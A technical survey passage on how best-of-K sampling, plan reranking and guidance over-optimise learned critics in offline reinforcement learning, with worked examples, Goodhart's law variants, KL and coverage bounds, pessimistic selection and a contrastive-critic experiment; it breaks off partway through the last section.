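# Over-optimising a learned critic in offline reinforcement learning: best-of-K sampling, reranking and guidance

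## Offline reinforcement learning, critics, and choosing among sampled actions

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. This suits problems where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, such as robotics and industrial control. Many current systems use two neural networks. One proposes actions that resemble those in the record. The other, the *critic*, scores each proposed action by predicting how well things will go if the system takes it, and the system executes the action with the highest score. Proposing more actions often improves the result up to a point, but critics make errors, and a longer list of candidates tends to include more actions that the critic overrates.

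### States, actions and values

Take a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. The *state* $s$ is the information the controller receives at one moment: the joint angles, the cup's position, the pressure in the gripper. The *action* $a$ is the command that goes to the motors for the next fraction of a second. After each action comes a *reward* $r$, a number fixed by the designers, here 1 when the cup comes to stand on the shelf and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

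$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t .$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cup that arrives after 50 steps yields a return of about 0.61, and one that arrives after 100 steps about 0.37, so a faster arm gets a higher return. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. A sloppy grip on the cup may be worth 0.5 if the policy responds to slipping by gripping again, and close to nothing if it does not. So an action's *true value*, the return it would actually lead to, is defined only for a given policy. A critic is a network trained to predict that value.

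### What changes when the data stay fixed

In online reinforcement learning, new data tends to correct a critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic overrates a sideways twist of the wrist. The arm tries the twist, the cup falls, the fall enters the training data, and the estimate comes down. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset of recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$, where $s'$ is the state that followed. If the twist is not in the dataset, no recorded step contradicts a high estimate for it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that improving the policy offline brings no new experience that could correct the critic.

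Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that DDPG, a well-known online algorithm, can fail badly when it learns from data without acting. They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them controlled the hopper. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert data. It soon moved to actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data evidently do not solve the problem, because they contain plenty of good actions but very little evidence about bad ones.

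### How a critic gets its numbers

A dataset records what happened after each action once, under whatever policy was then in charge. To estimate what would happen under a better policy, most critics learn partly from their own estimates, a procedure called *temporal-difference learning*. For each recorded step the training program computes a target,

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap $(y-Q(s,a))^2$. This is the Bellman target: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

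The error arises because the maximum is taken over every possible next action, including those absent from the data. Suppose the best recorded action at $s'$ is worth 0.6, while the wrist twist, which is not in the data, is worth 0 but the network values it at 0.9. With no immediate reward, the target becomes 0.89 instead of 0.59, and further training passes the error back to earlier states. The network can overestimate or underestimate unfamiliar actions, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, but the maximum tends to select the overestimates, which produces a persistent upward bias.

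A critic's errors tend to be largest *off-support*, in regions of states and actions that the dataset does not cover. The loss directly constrains the critic's output only where there are data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network generalises from those data, and it can be far too high or far too low.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which replaces the maximum over next actions with a state value $V(s')$. IQL fits $V$ to the critic's values for recorded actions using the asymmetric loss $|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to actions worth more than $V$, so $V$ settles at an upper *expectile*, a skewed average that approaches the value of the best recorded action as $\tau$ nears 1.

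IQL has become a standard critic, but its $\tau$ needs tuning. The best value depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls tuning it entirely offline a key challenge. IQL keeps unrecorded actions out of the critic's training, but a robot may later use the trained critic to score newly generated actions. Some of these actions may lie off-support, and training did not constrain their scores.

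### Cloning the data, then sampling from the clone

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, meaning that methods treat actions outside the dataset pessimistically. Some methods directly lower the critic's values for these actions. Others try to ensure that the critic evaluates only actions similar to those in the dataset, which requires a model of what such actions look like.

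*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy $\mu(a\mid s)$ to give high probability to the actions in the dataset, by maximising the average of $\log\mu(a\mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. Training does not use rewards, so on its own the cloned policy reproduces good and bad actions in roughly the proportions in which the data contain them. It is more useful as a *proposal*, the distribution from which a system draws candidate actions, because the critic can then pick out the good ones.

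How well this works depends on how closely the clone matches the behaviour in the data. For a long time the clone was usually a Gaussian, which has only one peak. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, illustrate the problem with a toy example in which a car starts midway between two endpoints and is rewarded for reaching either. The data include drives in both directions. A Gaussian fitted to them puts its peak in the middle, so the car stays where it is.

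Diffusion models removed this restriction. During training, a network learns to predict random noise added to recorded actions. To generate an action, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the current state as an input. Flow models similarly learn a velocity that carries a noise sample to an action. Both kinds of model can represent an action distribution with several separate peaks, so one sample may steer the car left and the next may steer it right.

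Drawing another action requires only another starting point, and the hardware can process many starting points in parallel. Each draw also needs few steps. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) got their best results on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, with five denoising steps, and found evaluation slow above twenty. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses one step, with a flow policy and an IQL critic. Drawing dozens of candidates for every movement of a robot is now common.

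### Three places for the critic

Once a proposal and a critic exist, a system can combine them at the moment of decision in several ways.

| | What the sampler draws | What the critic contributes | What the robot executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-K over actions** | $K$ separate actions | A score for each finished action | The top-scoring action |
| **Reranking of plans** | $K$ plans, each many steps long | A score for each finished plan | The start of the top-scoring plan |
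| **Guidance** | One action or plan, over several denoising steps | A push toward higher scores during the steps | The action or plan that results |

Best-of-K draws $a_1,\dots,a_K$ from $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ and executes the $a_i$ with the largest $Q(s,a_i)$. Many authors also call this reranking. The operation is the same for plans and for *action chunks*, which are short sequences of actions that a policy generates together and executes, in whole or in part, before observing the environment again.

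The planner in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of plan reranking. It samples a batch of possible sequences of future states, a critic selects one, and another network works out which action leads from the present state to the next state in that plan. Lu, Han and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that unguided sampling followed by selection can beat guided sampling, which most earlier diffusion planners had used.

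Guidance comes from image generation. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) brought it to planning. At every denoising step, a second network predicts the return of the partly denoised plan, and the gradient of that prediction shifts the plan slightly toward a higher predicted return. The robot then executes the first action and plans again.

Selection can only execute an action that the proposal produced, whereas guidance can reach actions that the unguided proposal would hardly ever generate. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion-DICE* that selection also risks choosing off-support actions, because a diffusion model that imitates the data still produces some, especially when it draws many samples, and critics tend to overrate them. Their method first guides sampling with a signal learned only from recorded actions, then selects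 among a few results. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) similarly steers plans for a walking robot with reward gradients, then ranks several of them.

*Search pressure* is how far selection or guidance moves the executed actions away from the proposal. It grows with $K$ in best-of-K sampling and with the strength of the push in guidance.

### From five candidates to robot foundation models

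Using a critic to choose among imitated actions predates diffusion policies. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, BCQ, to remedy the failures they had found. BCQ samples $K$ actions from a variational autoencoder (an earlier kind of generative model), lets a small network adjust each one within a fixed range, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a single sample and no adjustment, it amounts to behaviour cloning. As $K$ and the permitted adjustment grow, it approaches unrestricted Q-learning and the problems that causes offline. BCQ was the only method in their comparison that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task.

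Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, dropped the adjustment network and kept only sampling and selection. They proved that, in an idealised setting with a finite table of exact values, more candidates never give a worse policy. They also tested between 5 and 400 candidates on simulated walking and running tasks. Even a handful helped a great deal. On one task, choosing the best of five random actions raised the return from zero to about 2,000. On some datasets performance kept rising with $K$, consistent with the theorem, but on datasets that mixed half-trained and fully trained behaviour it tended to fall.

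The EMaQ paper suggests that a very large $K$ makes the sample more likely to include an off-support action with a wrong value, so a small $K$ acts as an implicit safeguard. This explanation is still plausible, but the paper's experiment does not quite establish it, because EMaQ uses the same $K$ to compute training targets and to choose actions afterwards. A decline in performance at large $K$ could come from harm to the critic during training, from poor action choices at execution, or from both.

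In 2022, Chen and colleagues sampled candidate actions from a diffusion model of the dataset and picked one at random with weights proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q(s,a))$. At $\alpha=0$ the critic has no influence, and as $\alpha$ grows the choice approaches plain best-of-K. In the same year, Janner and colleagues introduced a guided planner, Diffuser, partly to address a related problem with learned models of the world. They observed that strong optimisers exploit these models' errors and produce plans that "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They hoped to avoid this by making planning almost the same as sampling from the data. However, Diffuser still follows the gradient of a learned return predictor, which has errors of its own.

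IDQL, a year later, used the simplest form of the approach, with an IQL critic, a diffusion policy trained separately by behaviour cloning, and best-of-K at execution. $K$ plays no part in training here, so its effect is easier to isolate than in EMaQ. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues noticed that a basic diffusion network produced many outliers, to which the critic might give falsely high values. With that network, raising $K$ lowered the total score, most of all in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. With a larger and better regularised network, which produced fewer outliers, raising $K$ improved the locomotion scores and made little difference in AntMaze. The method for training the critic was the same in both cases. How many candidates a system can use without lowering its score therefore depends on both the proposal network and the critic. The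 main results used 128 candidates for locomotion and 32 for AntMaze.

The practice has since spread to large vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. One reason is that retraining such a model against a critic takes a lot of compute, while a small critic can rank the outputs of a frozen model. Lin and colleagues recommend the arrangement for large policies on these grounds, and add that one can change $K$ without retraining anything. However, finding the best $K$ normally takes trial runs, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

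Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Here the measure is the critic's score, and the goal is the true value of what the robot executes. *Over-optimisation* is the range in which more search pressure raises the score but lowers the true value. The score alone cannot reveal this, because adding candidates to a set can only raise its highest score or leave it unchanged. A fair test has to run episodes and compare the critic's choice with an alternative, such as an action drawn at random from the same candidates, a control that Lin and colleagues use. Even then, a policy that acts again a moment later may repair the damage before it shows in the result. The questions are therefore when more search makes the executed behaviour worse and whether anyone would notice.

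## Why a larger candidate set can select more error

Whether a larger $K$ helps in a given state depends on how the critic's errors are distributed across the candidates. If the errors are ordinary random noise, adding candidates makes the winning score less reliable but still improves the action. If the critic badly overrates even a small share of the candidates, adding candidates eventually makes the action worse.

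### Random noise

Let $Q$ be a candidate's true value and $S=Q+e$ its score, where $e$ is the critic's error. Suppose $Q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$. For an action picked at random, the critic's error then averages zero.

A critic can be unbiased for every action and still overrate, on average, the action it scores highest. Suppose three actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma_e=1$. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the critic overrates the selected action by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment in this way even when the estimates are unbiased.

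To get the general result, write $m_K$ for the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal numbers. It is 0 for $K=1$, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2}$, so the winning score averages $\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;m_K$. With normal distributions, true value makes up the same share of any score on average, namely $\lambda=\sigma_Q^2/(\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2)$, and error makes up the rest. Multiplying gives

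$$\mathbb E[Q_{\text{selected}}]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,m_K,\qquad \mathbb E[S_{\text{selected}}-Q_{\text{selected}}]=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,m_K .$$

Both quantities rise with $K$. If $\sigma_Q=\sigma_e=1$, the selected action is worth 0.73 at $K=4$ and 1.66 at $K=64$, and its score is too high by the same amounts. With a much noisier critic, $\sigma_e=2$, the action selected from 64 candidates is worth 1.05 and its score is 4.19 too high. The score then greatly overstates the action's value, but the robot would still do better than with fewer candidates.

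*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the same formula for the overestimate when one judge scores many items and keeps the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests the Gaussian model on language models that write four new versions of their own instructions at a time and keep the one that scores best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the winner's advantage on fresh questions was 1% to 51% of its advantage on the test. The Gaussian model predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across all settings and test sizes, but overestimated it where the true effects included extreme values.

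Rising candidate regret is not in itself a sign of over-optimisation. In the model, the best candidate has an average value of $\sigma_Q m_K$, so candidate regret is $\sigma_Q m_K(1-\sqrt\lambda)$. With equal variances, it grows from 0.30 at $K=4$ to 0.69 at $K=64$, although the selected action improves throughout. Regret grows because the best candidate's value rises faster with $K$ than the selected action's value.

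If the designers know $\lambda$, they can multiply every score by it and remove the disappointment, but the robot will still execute the same action because the order of the scores stays the same. Shrinking the scores can change their order only if some are noisier than others. With $\sigma_Q=1$, a score of 2 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.5, while a score of 1 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 0.8, so the second action has the higher expected value. A controller therefore needs an estimate of each score's error variance, which is hardest to obtain off-support.

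### A few badly overrated candidates

Suppose the critic ranks nearly all candidates perfectly, but gives a share $p$ of them, all very bad, higher scores than the rest. Best-of-K then executes one of these bad candidates whenever the set contains one. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) gives the probability of this as $1-(1-p)^K$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows.

Let $p$ be 5%, let each bad candidate be worth −3, and let the true values of the rest follow a standard normal distribution. The expected true value of the selected action is then

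$$(1-p)^K\,m_K\;-\;3\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^K\bigr].$$

| $K$ | Chance that the set contains a bad candidate | Expected value of the choice if it contains none | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.03 | +0.28 |
| 8 | 34% | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.77 | −0.90 |
| 64 | 96% | 2.34 | −2.80 |

In this table, the critic's winning score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. The true value of its choice peaks at three candidates, and with nine or more, the choice is worse than a random one.

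The hump arises because the expected gain from adding a candidate eventually falls below the expected loss. If the set has no bad candidates yet, a new one is good with probability 95% and raises the expected maximum from $m_K$ to $m_{K+1}$. With probability 5% it is bad, and the robot loses $m_K+3$. Going from two candidates to three, the expected gain is 0.27 and the expected loss is 0.18. Going from three to four, the gain is 0.17 and the loss is 0.19. The gain shrinks because the expected maximum of $K$ normal numbers grows more slowly as $K$ increases, while the loss grows slightly because the bad candidate displaces a better action.

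A smaller $p$ delays the decline. At $p=0.5\%$ the peak moves to about 19 candidates, where the selected action is worth 1.40. With 128 candidates, the selected action is again slightly worse than a random one.

The share $p$ depends on the proposal as well as the critic, which would explain why IDQL tolerated more candidates with its better-regularised network. The model also supports the EMaQ paper's explanation of why returns can fall at large $K$.

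A robot makes many decisions in an episode, so even very rare errors can matter. Suppose candidates are drawn independently, one in 10,000 is bad, and the critic scores a bad candidate highest whenever one appears. In an episode of 100 decisions, the chance of at least one bad choice is about 4% with 4 candidates per decision and 47% with 64. The harm depends on whether the controller can recover afterwards.

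The two models correspond to two of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018 and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as in the Gaussian model. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation held. The false-positive model describes this if the overrated actions lie off-support, where the critic's scores no longer track value, but the arithmetic is the same if the critic misjudges some actions that the data cover well.

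### Errors with heavy tails

The Gaussian model rules out a decline partly because very large Gaussian errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, replaced them with errors from a power law, which produces extreme values much more often. True values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. As they kept a smaller top fraction of candidates by score, the average true value first rose, then fell back to its level without selection. Almost every candidate with an extreme score has it because of a huge error, so the score no longer contains useful information about true value.

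Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Let $V$ be the true value, with a finite mean, and $X$ an independent error. Suppose that $X$ is *subexponential*, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. Suppose also that the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter: for some $c>1$, the ratio $t^{c}\Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to 0. Then

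$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb E[V].$$

So requiring an ever higher score brings no improvement in the limit. If instead the error's tail is so light that $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to 0, and $V$ has no upper bound, the limit is infinite.

The theorem is about candidates that score above a fixed threshold $t$, but it extends to best-of-$K$, with the runner-up's score in place of $t$. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the proposal, restricted to actions that score higher. The runner-up's score rises as $K$ grows, so the effective threshold rises too.

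Errors that are independent of true value can undo the benefit of selection, but they cannot make the winner worse on average than a candidate picked at random. This holds for any $K$ and any distribution of errors, because a more valuable candidate is always at least as likely to get the top score as a less valuable one. Random picks are therefore a useful control. If a critic's choices do worse than random picks from the same sets, its errors must be related to value, with some bad actions systematically overrated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of this kind in which the winner's expected value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

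Kwa and colleagues also found that the score distributions of two language reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. This is indirect evidence about the errors, and they think independence between error and true value fails in practice. For robot critics, dependence is the more obvious worry, because unfamiliar actions are often both bad and inaccurately scored.

### Measuring search pressure

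$K$ is easy to report but hard to relate to other ways of changing a policy. A common measure of search pressure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the distribution of executed actions and the proposal, which is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ more. It has a simple formula for best-of-K.

Give each candidate a rank $u$, the fraction of the proposal's samples that score lower. A random candidate's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $K$ has density $Ku^{K-1}$, so selection makes an action at rank $u$ exactly $Ku^{K-1}$ times as likely as it was under the proposal. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected actions. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/K$ among them,

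$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln K+(K-1)\,\mathbb E[\ln u]=\ln K-\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) at $K=4$, 1.84 at $K=16$ and 3.17 at $K=64$. At large $K$, each doubling of $K$ adds about 0.69 nats. The formula assumes that no two actions have the same score but does not otherwise depend on the critic, so a critic that ranked actions in an arbitrary fixed order would produce the same KL divergence as a perfect one. The KL divergence measures how strongly selection changes the policy, not whether the change is an improvement.

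*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure to study the reward models used with language models. These reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the study used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its judgements. The researchers then sampled many answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and scored it with the large model.

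As $K$ grew, the large model's score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better results and so did more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly changed the KL divergence at which the decline set in.

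By this formula, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows with the logarithm of $K$, reaching that point can take far more candidates. If the score peaked at 64 candidates, it would not return to its starting level until about 890,000. In the worked example above, the peak is at 3 candidates and the gain is gone by 9. The slower decline may not hold in offline reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers from the same model whose answers the proxies later ranked, whereas an offline critic learns from recorded actions and then ranks the output of an imperfect clone.

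"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the $\alpha$ term partly to regressional Goodhart and argues that extremal Goodhart probably explains most of the decline. It reasons that with independent Gaussian noise, or any sufficiently small bounded noise, the true score would keep rising with the proxy score, so neither kind of noise can explain the decline. Heavy-tailed noise still could, so the extremal explanation is likely but not proved.

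Gao and colleagues also trained the language model against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence than best-of-K for a comparable change in score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare best-of-K with training, and presumably with guidance, although it works well for comparing different values of $K$.

The density $Ku^{K-1}$ also shows how true value changes with $K$. If $g(u)$ is the average true value of actions at rank $u$, then best-of-K achieves an average of $\int_0^1 g(u)\,Ku^{K-1}\,du$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that this average has at most one turning point as $K$ grows, for any bounded true reward. That is too general, since a $g$ with several peaks can produce several turning points. The result holds if $g$ rises to a single peak and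 then falls, which is the usual picture of over-optimisation. The paper also gives a method for finding the best $K$, but it needs a sample of candidates with known true rewards, which an offline learner rarely has.

### Coverage and pessimism

How much can go wrong with a critic whose average error is known? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answered this for a language model responding to one prompt, and the same mathematics applies to a robot choosing an action in one state. They assume that true values lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$, and that the critic has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over the proposal's samples. They compare best-of-K with a better policy $\pi^\star$ and define the proposal's *coverage* of that policy as

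$$C=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(a)}{\mu(a)}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the proposal. A small $C$ means good coverage. If the better policy always uses a firm grip, and one in twenty of the proposal's samples is a firm grip, $C$ is 20, as long as the two policies agree on everything else about the grip.

Up to a constant factor, and once $K$ is large enough compared with $C$, the expected shortfall of best-of-K is at most

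$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{K}+\sqrt{K\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that the set contains no good action, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. The second reflects the critic's errors on the selected actions, and it grows with $\sqrt K$. This is because best-of-K can make an action up to $K$ times as likely as the proposal does, so the mean squared error of the selected actions can be up to $K\varepsilon^2$.

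In the worst case, the critic's error is concentrated in a region that the proposal reaches about once in $K$ samples. An error of size $\sqrt K\,\varepsilon$ there leaves the average squared error at $\varepsilon^2$, and a set of $K$ candidates has a good chance of including a sample from that region. This is the false-positive model with $p$ close to $1/K$. Huang and colleagues proved that there are problems in which best-of-K loses $\sqrt K\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

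A rough version of the bound, without the constant and the logarithm, shows the trade-off. With $R_{\max}=1$, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it falls from 0.45 at 16 candidates to 0.41 at about 30, then rises to 0.46 at 64 and 0.82 at 256. These are worst-case values, and a critic with the same average error may do much better if its errors fall on actions it ranks low anyway.

Even with the best $K$, the guarantee for best-of-K is only about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, leaving out $R_{\max}$ and logarithms, whereas the theoretical limit for any method is about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With the numbers above, that is 0.22 against 0.10 before constants. The difficulty is that $K$ must be large enough to find good actions but small enough to avoid the critic's worst mistakes.

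Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with a method they call *inference-time pessimism*. It changes the probability of each action by the factor

$$w(a)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat Q(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is now a cut-off score. The program draws $N$ candidates and sets $\lambda$ so that the average factor is 1. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to $w(a)$, and executes the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it falls back on an ordinary sample from the proposal.

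Adding candidates makes the program follow this target distribution more accurately without changing it. However large $N$ gets, the factor is never much larger than $R_{\max}/\beta$, whereas in best-of-K it can reach $K$. The target is the distribution that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the *χ² divergence* from the proposal, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. One planner discussed later sets its temperature with a related χ² rule.

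For any sufficiently large $N$, the shortfall is at most about

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\varepsilon^2/\beta ,$$

and with $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ this matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. The guarantee does not say that performance never falls as $N$ grows. It can fall if it starts out above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

The method also gives up some of the benefit of a good critic. In the worked example with 5% bad candidates, suppose each bad candidate scores 4 and the cut-off is −1, which corresponds to $\beta\approx1.28$. With enough samples, the method then executes a bad candidate about 20% of the time and achieves an expected true value of 0.04. This is far better than the −2.80 of best-of-64, but worse than the 0.30 of best-of-3. Pessimism protects against a $K$ that is much too large, but it still requires choosing $\beta$.

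The experiments are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues tested a small language model on school maths problems from GSM8K, sampling up to 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-K lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-K gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because it used the best $\beta$ for pessimism but a fixed, very large $K$ for best-of-K. On the same test, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-K as the number of answers grew, but kept improving with another pessimistic selection rule.

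Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to this theory's use of squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen. They instead measure how often the reward model misorders two random answers, and they judge a method by how often its answer beats a random one. By those standards, best-of-K with a well-chosen $K$ is optimal, although too large a $K$ still causes over-optimisation. Their objection to squared error applies equally to robot critics. Their measure of success is less suitable for robots, because a robot's return is an observable number and a rare disaster may matter far more than many small wins.

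### Accuracy among the top scores

Best-of-64 executes an action from the critic's top 5% in 96 of 100 decisions, and from its top 1% in 47. The critic's ranking of the other 95% therefore has little effect on which action is executed, but most measures of accuracy give every candidate the same weight.

In the example with 5% bad candidates, the critic orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-64 almost always executes a bad action. With 0.5% bad candidates, it orders 99% of pairs correctly, but its choice from 128 candidates is still worse than a random one. Sriraman and Block's pairwise error is more relevant to selection than squared error, but it is also an average over the whole proposal distribution.

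Critics that only pass or fail a candidate have the same problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that if a system keeps sampling until a check passes, its success rate approaches the check's *precision*, the share of passed answers that are correct. If a check passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy is always 90%, but its precision depends on how many answers are correct to begin with. When half are correct, precision is also 90%. When only one in ten is correct, precision is 50%, and further sampling cannot raise the success rate above that. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such a limit for programs that had to pass incomplete tests. When wrong programs were also penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

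A more useful test of a critic keeps the state fixed, draws many candidates from the proposal, and compares the true values of those with scores in the top few per cent. Pooling candidates from different states can hide the problem, because a critic may separate promising states from hopeless ones well but still rank the actions within each state badly. Singh found critics of this general kind in an experiment with known true values. Recalibration that only stretches or shifts the scores does not help, because the same action still scores highest.

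The test also has to use the proposal that will supply the candidates in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger language models pass a fixed check more often, and recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. In robotics, the true values are also usually unknown, so someone has to execute the actions, on a robot or in a simulator, and decide which policy takes over after the first step.

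## A test with known true values: contrastive critics choosing among 256 actions

Singh built a small problem in which a formula gives the true value of every action, and used four critics to choose from the same sets of 256 candidates. Three were *contrastive critics*, which learn to recognise the goals that tend to follow an action. On average, all three picked worse actions than a random draw would, although such critics score almost perfectly on the test researchers normally use for them.

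### Learning which goals follow an action

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the system receives the state $s$ and a goal $g$, such as a position to reach in a maze. Recorded movements are useful even without reward labels, because every state reached in a recording can serve as an example of a goal.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used such recordings to train a critic. For each recorded state and action, the training program picks a state that the robot visited later in the same episode, with nearer states more likely. This is a positive example. The program also pairs the same state and action with an unrelated state from elsewhere in the data, which gives a negative example. One network turns the state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, another turns the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and the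 score is their dot product:

$$f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g).$$

The program reads $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ as the probability that the example is positive, and adjusts both networks to make that probability accurate.

Let $p(g\mid s,a)$ be the probability of drawing $g$ as a positive example and $p(g)$ the probability of drawing it as a negative one. If both kinds of example are equally common, the correct probability is $p(g\mid s,a)/\bigl(p(g\mid s,a)+p(g)\bigr)$. Setting $\sigma(f)$ equal to this gives the ideal score,

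$$f^{\star}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} .$$

When the state and the goal are fixed, $p(g)$ is the same for every action, so the action with the highest ideal score is most likely to lead to the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that $p(g\mid s,a)$ is the action value for a reward equal to $1-\gamma$ times the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. A perfect contrastive critic would therefore rank actions correctly.

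The value here is that of the policy that collected the data, averaged over the goals it was pursuing. If the recorded robot often wandered off after a good first step, a perfect critic would give that step a low score, even though a better policy would go on to reach the goal.

### How the order can go wrong

The critic is trained to distinguish goals that followed an action from goals that did not. Best-of-K sampling uses it to rank different actions for the same goal, which it can do badly even if it does well on the training task.

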